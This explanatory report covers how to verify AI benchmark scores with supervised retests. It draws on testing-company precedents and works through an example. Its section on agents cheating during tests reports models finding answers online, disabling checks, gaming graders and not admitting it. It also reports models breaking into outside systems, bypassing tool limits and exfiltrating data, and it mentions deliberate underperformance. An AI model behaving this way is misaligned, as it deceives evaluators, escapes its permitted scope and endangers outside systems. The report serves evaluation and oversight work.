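| Number of attempts | Extra tries raise the score | Fix the number beforehand |
| Record of the run | Nobody notices that the model cheated | Save every action, output and error |

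The number of attempts alone can produce a large gap. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent try, it has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five. A developer that counts any success in five tries will report a much higher score than an evaluator who allows one.

The evaluator has to know the first test's conditions to match them, but developers seldom publish them in full. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the reports left out at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. An evaluator who guesses the settings could therefore find a gap between the original and retest scores that has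 nothing to do with cheating or contamination.

### Agents that cheat during a test

An agent can inflate its score during the test, even if its developer did nothing wrong. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used an AI tool to search the centre's old test records for cheating. They distinguish solution contamination, in which the model finds information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, in which it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring.

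On Cybench, a set of computer-security puzzles, at least 0.3% of runs succeeded because the model found an answer or a walkthrough online. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists three such cases by OpenAI's GPT-5, one by its o3 and none by the other models. On SWE-bench Verified, some models looked up later versions of the code they were supposed to fix, and others switched off checks. The highest rate was 4.8%, on an internal security benchmark where models crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended weakness.

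A model that looks up answers can score higher on public items than on a retest's fresh items, because the answers to the public items may be online while those to the fresh items are not. This gap resembles contamination, even if the model never saw the items in training. A model that games the grader may show no gap, since both sets of items often share the same scoring software. The evaluator has to read the record of the runs to find out what happened.

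Looking up answers can raise a model's score considerably. NIST describes how Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, caught models searching for the answers to benchmarks they were taking. Blocking Hugging Face, a website that hosts many of these benchmarks, lowered the models' performance by about 15%.

Newer agents have gone much further to get answers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reports that the models had worked out that Hugging Face held the solutions. OpenAI had removed the safeguards that normally limit such attacks, so the incident is weak evidence of how often its models would do this in ordinary use.

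Less dramatic attempts are common in security tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked for cheating attempted it in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. That figure counts attempts, so it isn't comparable with CAISI's figures for successful cheating. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often, and AISI thinks the details of their training matter more.

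Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI therefore combines an automatic monitor with a manual review of the records. Outside evaluators may not have time for this if a developer wants to release a model quickly.

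The evaluator also has to decide how to score a run in which the model cheated. Suppose a model appears to solve 60 of 100 tasks, 12 of them by cheating. Counting those 12 as failures gives 48%, while leaving them out gives 48 of 88, or 55%. The model might have solved some of the 12 if no shortcut had been available, so its ability probably lies between 48% and 60%. If the developer reported 60%, the scoring rule could determine whether the model is flagged. The evaluator should therefore choose the rule before the test and publish both the 48% and 60% limits.

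### Limits on the test environment

Supervision also has to protect people outside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by its Claude models, some on websites run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact in the cases it had identified.

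The link-shortening case illustrates why a restriction inside a tool is weaker than a network with no outside connection. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

An evaluator can also leave a connection open by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude reached the internet through an outside evaluator's misconfigured test environment and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, which may have led Claude to doubt that those systems were real. Anthropic now advises evaluators to tell the model not to use the internet, instead of claiming that it can't. Clearer information may not be enough, because Claude Mythos 5 still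 took offensive actions when Anthropic edited a record to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation.

Anthropic asks outside evaluators who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to connect the test environment only to the model by default. Before the real test, it asks them to have the model try to escape, under close supervision, and to confirm that every task is solvable. During the test, it asks that a monitor end any run that goes beyond the permitted scope.

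An incident at AISI supports the advice about solvable tasks. The institute had accidentally made a security task impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI found no damage, but nobody could tell an honest failure from a broken test until somebody read the record.

Cutting off internet access makes some tests less realistic. In another security test, AISI left it on because a human attacker would have it. On 28 July 2026, the institute's monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. For tasks that require only reading, an evaluator could provide a saved copy of the relevant web pages instead of live access.

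An alignment evaluation needs different limits, because an evaluator who removes every opportunity to break the rules can't learn whether the model would take one. It is safer to simulate an opportunity than to provide a real one. Anthropic did this when it studied a model it had deliberately trained in flawed environments. A second model imitated the responses of every tool, so the tested model could attack simulated systems without touching real ones. However, the model may notice the simulation, which brings back the problem of evaluation awareness.

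### PeerBench and the LLM Olympiad

Two proposals describe a complete supervised exam for AI models. Wohnig and colleagues designed PeerBench as a continuous test with items from many contributors. Cruz and Aji's LLM Olympiad is an occasional event, perhaps once a year, modelled on international competitions for school students.

| Step | PeerBench | LLM Olympiad |
|---|---|---|
| Writing items | Contributors write tests in announced fields, such as mathematics | Authors answer an open call, and a committee keeps even the types of task secret |
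| Checking items | At least three reviewers rate each test, which affects its weight | The committee looks for ambiguity and scoring loopholes before the event |
| Entering a model | The developer can register at any time | The developer commits to one version before a deadline |
| Running the test | A central server schedules the queries, and the test's author records and scores the answers | The organisers run every entry in one harness with the same limits |
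| Publication | The platform publishes each test, with the models' answers, when it retires | The organisers publish all the tasks, the scoring code and the harness after the results |
| Next test | New items continually replace old ones | The committee prepares a new set |

Both proposals prevent secret changes to the items with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from a file. Changing the file changes the code. The organisers publish the code before the test and the items afterwards, so anyone can check that they match. The fingerprint doesn't show whether somebody leaked the items in the meantime.

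Developers can prepare less for the Olympiad because they know its rules and limits, but not whether the tasks will involve extracting facts, reasoning or something else. Each developer has to choose one version of its model before anyone outside the committee sees the tasks, so it can't choose whichever version does best on them.

PeerBench scores a new model immediately, but on tests that the same developer's earlier models may already have answered. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that items from these tests could have leaked into the new model's training data. They expect the score to become fair once PeerBench has retired all the tests that predate the model. They also propose testing registered models at the same time on secret items, which would be fairer but would make developers wait.

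Wohnig and colleagues call for a sealed environment that is identical for every model, but the PeerBench prototype sends its questions to servers run by the models' developers. The platform therefore can't confirm which model or tools produced an answer.

PeerBench's weighting rule has weaknesses too. Reviewers rate each test from −1 to 2, and its weight in a model's score is:

weight = 0.7 × average rating + 0.3 × contributor's reputation

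The reputation term has a maximum of 2, and negative weights become zero. A test with an average rating of −0.5 from a contributor with the maximum reputation gets a weight of −0.35 + 0.6 = 0.25, so it still counts despite the negative rating. A reviewer's reputation depends on agreement with the consensus, so one who spots a flaw the others missed may lose reputation. Wohnig and colleagues describe the formula as one version that may change.

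The Olympiad's main statistical weakness is its small number of task types. Cruz and Aji suggest a pilot with 5 to 10 tasks of 100 to 500 items each. If a model's scores on different types of task have a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over eight tasks estimates broad ability with a standard error of about 7 points. Adding thousands of items of the same eight types would hardly reduce that error. Cruz and Aji therefore recommend reporting each task separately.

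Neither design is a complete verification retest. If the Olympiad includes a task type that no public benchmark covers, there is no first score to compare with the result. To check a particular claim by a developer, the organisers would have to include a parallel form of the benchmark the claim is based on.

PeerBench has a prototype online, but Wohnig and colleagues present no evidence that it reduces score inflation. Nobody had run an LLM Olympiad when Cruz and Aji published their proposal, though other competitions had tried many of its parts. SemEval, a series of language-processing contests, releases its test data only during the evaluation period, and TREC, a similar series for search systems, has long used surprise topics and central judging. These precedents suggest that organisers can run such events, but they don't show that sealed task types would make AI scores more accurate.

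### Who can see the items

An evaluator who has to send secret test questions to the developer's servers can either use each question only once or rely on the developer's promise not to keep them. The alternative is to run the model somewhere the developer can't see the questions.

The simplest protection is to use each item only once. A developer that keeps the items then can't use them to raise a later model's score directly, although it can still train on similar problems. But replacing items is expensive. If 200 good ones cost $300 each, retesting one model uses up $60,000 of items. Testing four developers' models at the same time would reduce this to $15,000 each, and all four would face the same questions. The evaluator should also finish any repeated runs before the developer has time to use what it has seen.

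A contract can forbid the developer from storing, viewing or training on the items. This is cheaper and lets the evaluator reuse items, but a breach is hard to detect. The evaluator could check by testing the developer's next model on some used items and some fresh ones of equal difficulty. A much higher score on the used items would suggest that they had leaked, though by then the leak could already have affected other tests. ARC Prize relies on such a promise for its semi-private puzzles.

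Neither single-use items nor a contract proves which model answered. A developer could recognise the evaluator's account and send its questions to a stronger model, or let the usual model reason for longer. Cruz and Aji propose asking developers to commit to a version and repeating some items to look for changes, but they concede that this can't detect hidden routing. They would therefore list results from developers' servers separately, as less certain than results from models the organisers run themselves.

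Running the model on the evaluator's own computers solves most of these problems, but developers of closed models don't want to hand over the weights. Wohnig and colleagues suggest packaging such a model in a software container. But a container alone doesn't hide its contents from the machine's owner, so the developer would still have to trust the evaluator.

Secure hardware could reduce how much the developer and the evaluator need to trust each other. Some processors keep data encrypted in memory while they work on it and issue a signed statement of which software is running. Once both parties had checked that the software would release only the agreed results, the developer could load its weights and the evaluator could load its test items. The evaluator would also need proof that the loaded weights are the ones customers use. Such a system would take more work to set up than a contract,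 and a flaw in the hardware or software could expose the weights or the items.

### Cost, trust and public scrutiny

The most practical objection to supervised exams is their cost, since somebody has to write new items, run the models and check the records. Wohnig and colleagues propose that a neutral organisation such as NIST or MLCommons run the service, funded by submission fees and public money. Good items may be harder to get than funding. The Olympiad would bar task authors from entering models in the same round, or at least keep them away from the sealed tasks. Cruz and Aji offer authors public credit and awards, but admit that recruiting them for an unproven event may be difficult.

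A supervised exam also takes time. The schedule that Cruz and Aji suggest runs 13 to 18 weeks from the call for tasks to the end of testing, and a developer may release another model in that time. An annual exam can reveal inflated scores across the industry, but it will often come too late for somebody deciding whether to use a particular model.

Supervised exams also place a lot of trust in the people who hold the test items. Cruz and Aji propose giving the rules, the tasks, the testing and the final report to separate groups, so that no group controls the whole process. In PeerBench, Wohnig and colleagues spread the writing and reviewing among many contributors, who deposit money and lose it for misconduct. But a central server still admits participants, schedules tests and applies penalties, so its operator also needs independent oversight.

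Evaluators can also depend on developers for access to the models they test. AISI can switch off developers' filters because it is a trusted testing partner. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the July incidents and resumed them under its new practices. The pause was a reasonable safety measure, but it shows that a developer can decide when and how outsiders test a model before release. An evaluator who fears losing access may hesitate to publish an unwelcome result.

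Critics also object that secret items prevent outsiders from finding errors. Both proposals address this by making the secrecy temporary. Wohnig and colleagues would publish statistics on the items' topics and difficulty before releasing the items themselves, and would keep retired items available for practice. Temporary secrecy works well for errors in the items, which anyone can check later, but less well for errors in the testing of closed models, because outsiders can't repeat the run if the developer has changed or withdrawn the model. Some items, such as tests of hacking ability, may also be too dangerous to publish in full, and Cruz and Aji allow delays or redactions for these.

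### What state laws require

Of the three US states with laws on advanced AI (California, Illinois and New York), only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement applies to large developers of the most advanced models and starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

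The audit covers the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer apart from a fee that can't depend on the result. The developer has to show the auditor unredacted versions of its published documents, according to Wilson Sonsini. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the developer has to publish only a high-level summary of the audit.

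A compliance audit differs from a retest because an auditor could confirm that a developer followed its published safety procedures without running the model on any new test items. Illinois developers also have to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but this duty doesn't require them to arrange outside testing.

DLA Piper (2026) reports that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, but the developers would still hire the auditors.

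## Setting up a retest for AI models

An evaluator can retest AI models without a law requiring it. The procedure in the table combines methods from hiring, college admissions and AI research. Evidence supports some of the steps, while others are inferences about what should work for AI.

| Step | What the evaluator does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Select | Picks some models at random, and others because of unusual scores or high-stakes claims | Admissions practice for unusual scores, inference for the rest |
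| 2. Write items | Prepares two secret batches that match the public items | Evidence from GSM1k and the copy of TruthfulQA |
| 3. Re-run | Repeats the public test in its own harness | Evidence that settings change scores |
| 4. Compare | Gives both sets to clean reference models | Evidence that fresh items can differ in difficulty, inference about how many models to use |
| 5. Flag | Flags gaps that chance would rarely produce | Standard statistics, inference about error rates for AI |
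| 6. Extend | Gives flagged models the second batch | Evidence from hiring, inference for AI |
| 7. Listen | Shows the developer the evidence and considers its reply | Admissions practice, inference for AI |
| 8. Decide | Confirms the score, replaces it or marks it unconfirmed | Inference |

In this example, the developer of a fictional language model called Heron reports a score of 83% on a public benchmark with 500 items.

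### Choosing which models to retest

Testing companies have long used large score jumps to decide whom to investigate. In the 1990s, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the SAT, a US college entrance exam, took a closer look at the answer sheet of any student who gained 250 points on one section or 350 in total, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Murray v. Educational Testing Service* (1999). A large jump led only to this review. Honest students rarely gain that much. Of 1,772 students who scored 700 in spring 1995 and retook the test that autumn, only six scored above 1,000, and the best reached 1,130. ACT, which runs a rival exam, had a similar rule in the 1980s for gains of more than six points within 20 months, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Langston v. Act* (1989).

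AI evaluators need a trigger other than a large gain in score, because new models often make real gains that large. GPT-6 Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 would have triggered a retest under any rule based on gains. A score is more suspicious when it is much higher than the model's results on related benchmarks would predict. Suppose Heron's 83% is 12 points above that prediction, so the evaluator selects Heron for a retest.

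Complaints from people who use the scores are another useful trigger for a retest. ETS (2024) gives institutions a form for questioning a score on the GRE, its graduate admissions test, and one of the reasons they can select is an unusual score change. A company could similarly report to an AI evaluator that a model is much weaker at programming than its published scores indicate.

Some claims matter enough to justify a retest even if nothing looks wrong. For example, a developer might cite a low score on a test of dangerous abilities as its reason for releasing a model with few safeguards. The evaluator should run a retest for every claim of this kind.

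ACT doesn't choose scores to review at random, according to ACT's *Conducting Individual Score Reviews* (2024). An AI evaluator should, because random retests deter developers from inflating scores by plausible amounts and help estimate how common inflation is. If developers release 40 models a year and the evaluator draws ten, each model has a 25% chance of a retest. A developer that releases four models has about a 70% chance of having at least one retested. The estimate of inflation will be rough, however. Even if all ten scores are sound, as many as nine of the 40 models could plausibly have inflated scores.

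The evaluator should analyse randomly drawn models separately from suspicious ones, because a flag is more likely to be correct for a model that already looked suspicious. Suppose the retest has 80% power and a 1% false positive rate. If 5% of the randomly drawn models have inflated scores, about 81% of the flags in that group will be correct. If 30% of the suspicious models have inflated scores, about 97% of the flags in that group will be correct.

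### How many fresh items to write

The number of fresh items needed depends on how small a gap the evaluator wants to detect. For 80% power at a one-sided 1% threshold, the true gap must be about 3.17 times its standard error. The table applies the earlier pass-rate formula to a model that scores 80% on the public items, assuming the fresh items are equally hard.

| True gap | Fresh items needed with 500 public items | Items needed on each form if both are the same length |
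|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 120 | 170 |
| 10 points | 310 | 370 |
| 8 points | 630 | 570 |
| 5 points | Impossible | 1,400 |

With 500 public items, this comparison cannot reliably detect a 5-point gap because the public score is too uncertain. Even with unlimited fresh items, the smallest gap it could detect with 80% power is 5.7 points. Detecting smaller gaps therefore requires a larger public benchmark as well as more fresh items.

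Using reference models changes the number of fresh items needed. With one reference model whose results are unrelated to the tested model's, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 1,200 items instead of 310. But the same items tend to be hard for different models, so their results are often related, which lowers the number. With four equally variable reference models whose gaps each have a correlation of 0.5 with the tested model's and with one another, about 165 items would be enough. The evaluator won't know the correlation beforehand, so it is sensible to plan for 310.

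Heron's evaluator wants two batches of 310 items, one to test every model and one that stays sealed until a model is flagged for a retest. GSM1k kept only 57% of the problems collected for it. At that rate, the evaluator has to commission about 1,100 items to get 620. If each usable item costs $300, the two batches cost $186,000, or $4,650 per model if 40 models share them.

### Heron's first retest

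The evaluator first runs the 500 public items in its own harness, and Heron scores 80% instead of the reported 83%. Both scores come from the same items, so leaked answers can't explain the 3-point difference. The difference must come from the settings, chance, or the developer's choice of which run to report. The evaluator publishes this difference separately and compares the 80% with Heron's score on fresh items.

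Heron then scores 70% on the first fresh batch. Four reference models about as capable as Heron, whose training ended before the benchmark's release, fall from an average of 76% to 73%. The evaluator runs these models on its own computers so that the fresh items don't leak. Heron's raw gap is 10 points, and subtracting the reference models' 3-point fall leaves a net gap of 7.

With a correlation of 0.5, the net gap has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so z is about 2.8. This is above the one-sided threshold of 2.32, so Heron receives a flag. It is also above the two-sided threshold of 2.58.

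On the second batch, Heron scores 72% and the reference models average 74%. The net gap is now 6 points and z is about 2.4, so the flag stands. The evaluator analyses this batch separately because bad luck may have exaggerated the gap on the first one.

A second batch that produces no flag wouldn't clear the model either. If Heron's true gap is 6 points, a batch of 310 items with these reference models has only about a 54% chance of producing a flag. The evaluator needs a label for this result, and "unconfirmed" is more accurate than "cleared".

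### Testing many models at once

If 40 clean models each have a 1% chance of a false flag and their results are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is about 33%. In practice, all the models answer the same fresh items, so false flags are more likely to come in groups, for example when the items are unusually hard for models of one type.

The evaluator could keep the chance of any false flag near 1% by dividing the significance threshold by 40. Flagging a model would then require a z of about 3.48. Without reference models, detecting a 10-point gap with 80% power would take about 980 fresh items, three times as many as before.

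Using the second batch as a check on the first takes fewer resources. An honest model has a 1% chance of a flag on the first batch but only about a 0.08% chance of a flag on both. The chance of two flags would be 0.01% if the results were independent, but both use the same public score. Among 40 honest models, the chance that any gets two flags is about 3.2%. Requiring two flags also lowers power. Without reference models, two batches of 310 items would both flag a true 10-point gap only about 67% of the time.

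A model with an inflated score may also pass if its developer can keep requesting retests. With 80% power, each retest has a 20% chance of missing the inflation, so a developer allowed three retests has about a 49% chance of at least one pass. The evaluator should therefore allow one retest per model version and publish every result.

### Choosing the threshold

The 1% threshold is a convention, and the right choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Fauss and Choi observe that designers of fraud detectors have traditionally aimed for a certain detection rate and accepted the resulting false alarms. They propose first deciding how many false alarms are acceptable among honest test takers, then accepting whatever detection rate results. They concede that this can be hard to defend because it may let more cheats through.

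Their approach suits a public ranking. Heron's developer could lose customers over a false flag, while missing some inflation leaves the model ranked a few places too high. If a false flag is twice as harmful as a miss, the earlier decision rule supports acting only when the probability of inflation is above 67%. That probability depends on how common inflation is as well as on the retest result.

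The traditional approach suits a safety decision, where the greater danger may be a score that is too low. Suppose Heron's developer requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and reports that Heron solves 40%. If the true figure is 50%, missing the difference could put a dangerous model on sale without those safeguards, while a false alarm would only delay the release. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, further investigation is worthwhile even when the probability of an understated score is 1%.

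A looser significance threshold also reduces the number of tasks needed. To detect a rise from 40% to 50% with 80% power, the evaluator needs about 490 tasks on each form at a one-sided 1% threshold, but only about 220 at 10%. Fresh tasks alone may not reveal deliberate underperformance, so the evaluator also has to vary how test-like the tasks look and how hard it pushes the model to succeed.

Whichever threshold the evaluator chooses, it should check whether some groups of models get more false flags than others. Models that run on their developers' servers might, because an outage can cut off an answer. Fauss and Choi argue that equal rates aren't the goal, since honest test takers may well prefer false-flag rates of 5% and 15% for two groups to rates of 30% and 35%, even though the latter are closer together.

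### What to announce

The evaluator should announce that retests happen and explain the rules, but keep the dates and the items secret. The announcement may deter developers from inflating their scores, and the secrecy stops them from preparing for a particular test. ETS similarly tells the public that it conducts unannounced audits for security.

Cruz and Aji sum up the idea as "surprise in content, predictability in rules". Their example of a published syllabus limits each answer to 1,000 characters and 30 seconds. They also recommend deciding beforehand what happens when the test goes wrong. The organisers might allow one retry after an infrastructure failure, and they would disclose any scoring bug, fix it and rerun every model. Without such rules, an evaluator could be tempted to look for bugs only when it dislikes a result.

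An evaluator that announces its retest programme loses some of the research value that the unannounced Spanish retest had. This is probably worth it, because the programme's main purpose is to make published scores reliable.

The timing of a retest is harder to keep secret with AI models than with job applicants. A developer that has to switch on special access for the evaluator knows that a test is coming and could substitute a better version of the model. If the evaluator had permanent access and used it regularly, the developer couldn't easily tell which requests belonged to a retest. For a model already on sale, the evaluator could use an ordinary customer account. Neither arrangement has been used much for retests, so their effectiveness is an inference.

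### How ACT and ETS handle questioned scores

Admissions testing companies have decades of experience handling flagged scores. ACT's *Examinee Terms and Conditions* explains that the company's reviews decide whether a score is valid, not whether the student cheated. A student under review can submit documents supporting the score, take a free private retest, or cancel the score. ETS describes a different procedure for the GRE in its 2026–27 bulletin.

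| | ACT | ETS, for the GRE |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for cancelling | A good-faith reason to think the score invalid, based on substantial evidence | Substantial evidence that the score is invalid |
| Retest | Free and private, to confirm the old score | Possibly a voucher for a future test |
| Student's evidence | A review panel considers it | The Office of Testing Integrity considers it, for US test takers |
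| Outside review | Arbitration, normally using documents alone | Possibly arbitration, for US test takers only |

ETS defines substantial evidence as enough to persuade a reasonable person, even if it doesn't show that something is more likely than not. Under this standard, ETS could cancel a score that is probably valid. An AI evaluator could use such a low standard to order more testing, but should require stronger evidence to replace a score.

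An ETS voucher lets a student earn a new score after losing the old one. ACT's private retest can instead save the old score. According to FairTest's *FACT SHEET* (2026), ACT accepts the old score if the new one is no more than three points lower, so a student with a questioned 24 needs at least a 21. FairTest, a group critical of standardised tests, wrote the guide for students whom ACT suspects of cheating.

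Until November 2022, ETS listed a free retest among the options for TOEFL, its English test, according to TOEFL Resources' *More on TOEFL and GRE Score Cancelations*. It then ruled out appeals, and test takers outside the US seem to have lost any chance to contest a cancellation. Some other programmes still offer a retest. The options in ETS's *Scoring Policies* for Georgia's teaching exams include a free retest and letting the state's standards commission decide whether to accept the score.

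A 2017 booklet from ETS on teacher licensing describes two safeguards worth copying. A separate panel reviewed each case after the first investigators had finished, and ETS reported the score if even one member thought the evidence insufficient. Test takers could also have ETS send the whole file to the institution that wanted the score, which then made its own decision. However, ETS cancelled the score before sending the file, and some institutions wouldn't review such files.

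FairTest criticizes ACT's procedure on three grounds. A student who takes the private retest gives up the right to submit documents or go to arbitration, so one poor performance can decide the case. The review panel is made up of ACT employees, though they come from outside the testing division. ACT also wins a large share of arbitrations held without a hearing, though this may be partly because it pursues only strong cases. An AI evaluator should avoid the first two problems by letting the developer respond after the retest and by giving the final decision to people who didn't run the retest.

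To protect students' reputations, ACT generally continues to report a score during a review and doesn't tell colleges why it cancelled one. Its standard letter explains that there are many possible reasons, including illness and disturbances in the test room. But FairTest warns that colleges tend to infer cheating anyway. Neutral wording may therefore do little good if people see it only on suspicious scores.

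### What the courts settled

In *Langston* and *Murray*, US appeals courts held that a testing company can cancel a score in good faith without proving that the student cheated. In both cases, the company compared answer sheets after a large score gain.

Terry Langston's ACT score rose from 10 to 20 in six months. ACT found that 189 of his 219 answers matched those of someone with the next test booklet, including 70 identical wrong answers. Langston sent letters of support but refused to provide his school transcript, retake the test or go to arbitration. ACT cancelled the score, and he sued. In 1989, the Eleventh Circuit ruled for ACT, which had said in its registration booklet that it reserved the right to cancel scores. The court considered it unreasonable to require an eyewitness, since ACT could then never catch most cheats.

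Kerry Murray's SAT score rose from 700 to 1300 in 1996, after a four-week preparation course. In a section of 15 trial questions that varied by booklet, Murray and a student sitting diagonally in front of him had different questions but gave the same answer on 13. The other student got all 15 right and Murray got three. The matching answers are strong evidence of copying, much like a model's use of a hidden rule from the old version of a task. Murray agreed to a retest and scored 800. In 1999, the Fifth Circuit ruled that the Educational Testing Service owed him only a good-faith investigation and had provided one. The court gave no opinion on whether he had cheated.

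Good faith does require the company to consider the student's evidence. In a third case, Brian Dalton's SAT score rose by 410 points, and ETS doubted the result because of differences in handwriting. *Court Backs Test-Taker in Suit Against ETS* (Ponessa, 1996) reported that New York's highest court ruled 5–2 that ETS had breached its contract by failing to weigh Dalton's evidence. The court ordered ETS to reconsider the evidence but did not order it to release the score, according to LSD.law's *Dalton v. Educ. Testing Serv*.

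These rulings concern students and contracts, so they are only a rough guide to disputes over AI models. They suggest that before any test, an evaluator should get the developer to agree in writing to the rules, including the right to withdraw a score. Even then, the contract may not settle every dispute. Applerouth's *ACT Lawsuit Sees Victory for Students, While SAT Lawsuit Drops* describes a judge who let a student's lawsuit against ACT go to trial, partly because students have no real alternative to the ACT and SAT. A small AI developer that depends on a single leaderboard could make a similar argument.

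The Eleventh Circuit rejected Langston's constitutional claim because ACT is a private organisation, so public evaluators such as CAISI, a US government body, may face stricter rules. The standard of proof may still be modest. In *Caveon Data Forensics*, Robert Hunt, a former lawyer for the test-security company Caveon, discusses a 1991 New Jersey case about a teaching exam. The court applied constitutional standards but let ETS cancel a score if there was a substantial question about its validity, without having to show misconduct. Caveon sells this kind of statistical analysis, so Hunt's optimism about how courts will treat it deserves some caution.

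Publishing an accusation of cheating also risks a defamation claim. Langston's claims of libel and slander failed partly because ACT had discussed the investigation only with him, his lawyer and school staff. An evaluator that publishes its results couldn't rely on the same defence, which is another reason to publish the scores without any claim about cheating.

### Outcomes short of an accusation

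The evaluator can describe every result without saying why the scores differ.

| Retest result | What the evaluator publishes | Label |
|---|---|---|
| No flag, and a gap of 10 points is implausible | Both scores, with the first one standing | Confirmed |
| No flag, but a gap of 10 points is still plausible | Both scores | Unconfirmed |
| A flag on the first batch only | Both scores | Unconfirmed |
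| A flag on both batches | The retest score in place of the first | Replaced |

The first two rows differ because a retest can fail to detect a gap that exists. With a standard error of 2.5 points, the 95% confidence interval extends about 5 points either side of the estimate. A model with a net gap of 2 points could then count as confirmed, since the interval ends at about 7. With the same gap and a standard error of 5 points, the interval would reach about 12 and the score would stay unconfirmed.

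"Unconfirmed" should also be the default label for every score that nobody has retested. Otherwise, readers may treat the label as a polite accusation, as colleges do with cancelled ACT scores. If most developers' scores carry it, it means only that no independent test has confirmed the result.

Heron received two flags, so the evaluator sends Heron's developer the results and the disputed items before publishing anything. The developer replies that six items in the second batch have wrong official answers. An independent expert agrees, and the evaluator removes those items for every model. Heron's score rises from 72% to 73.4%, but the reference models had failed the same six items, so their average also rises, from 74% to 75.5%. The net gap is still about 6 points because the faulty items had lowered all the scores by about the same amount.

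The evaluator therefore replaces Heron's 83% with 74%, which is the 80% from the re-run minus the 6-point net gap. It gives a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 79% and publishes the developer's reply with the result. It doesn't claim that Heron was trained on the benchmark, because a narrow skill at familiar-looking items could produce the same gap.

The interval matters more than the label. If Heron had solved two more items in the second batch, z would have been about 2.2 instead of 2.4 and the label would have been "unconfirmed", but the estimated gap would have changed by less than a point. Someone choosing between Heron and a rival that scores 76% should treat the two as roughly equal whichever label Heron gets.

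A safety decision can't always wait for the review to finish. A ranking can keep showing the first score in the meantime, as ACT usually does, but a developer deciding on safeguards should assume the more dangerous of the two scores until the evaluator has settled the question. If Heron scores 50% on the hacking tasks in the retest, the developer should add the extra safeguards, even though its own test gave 40%.
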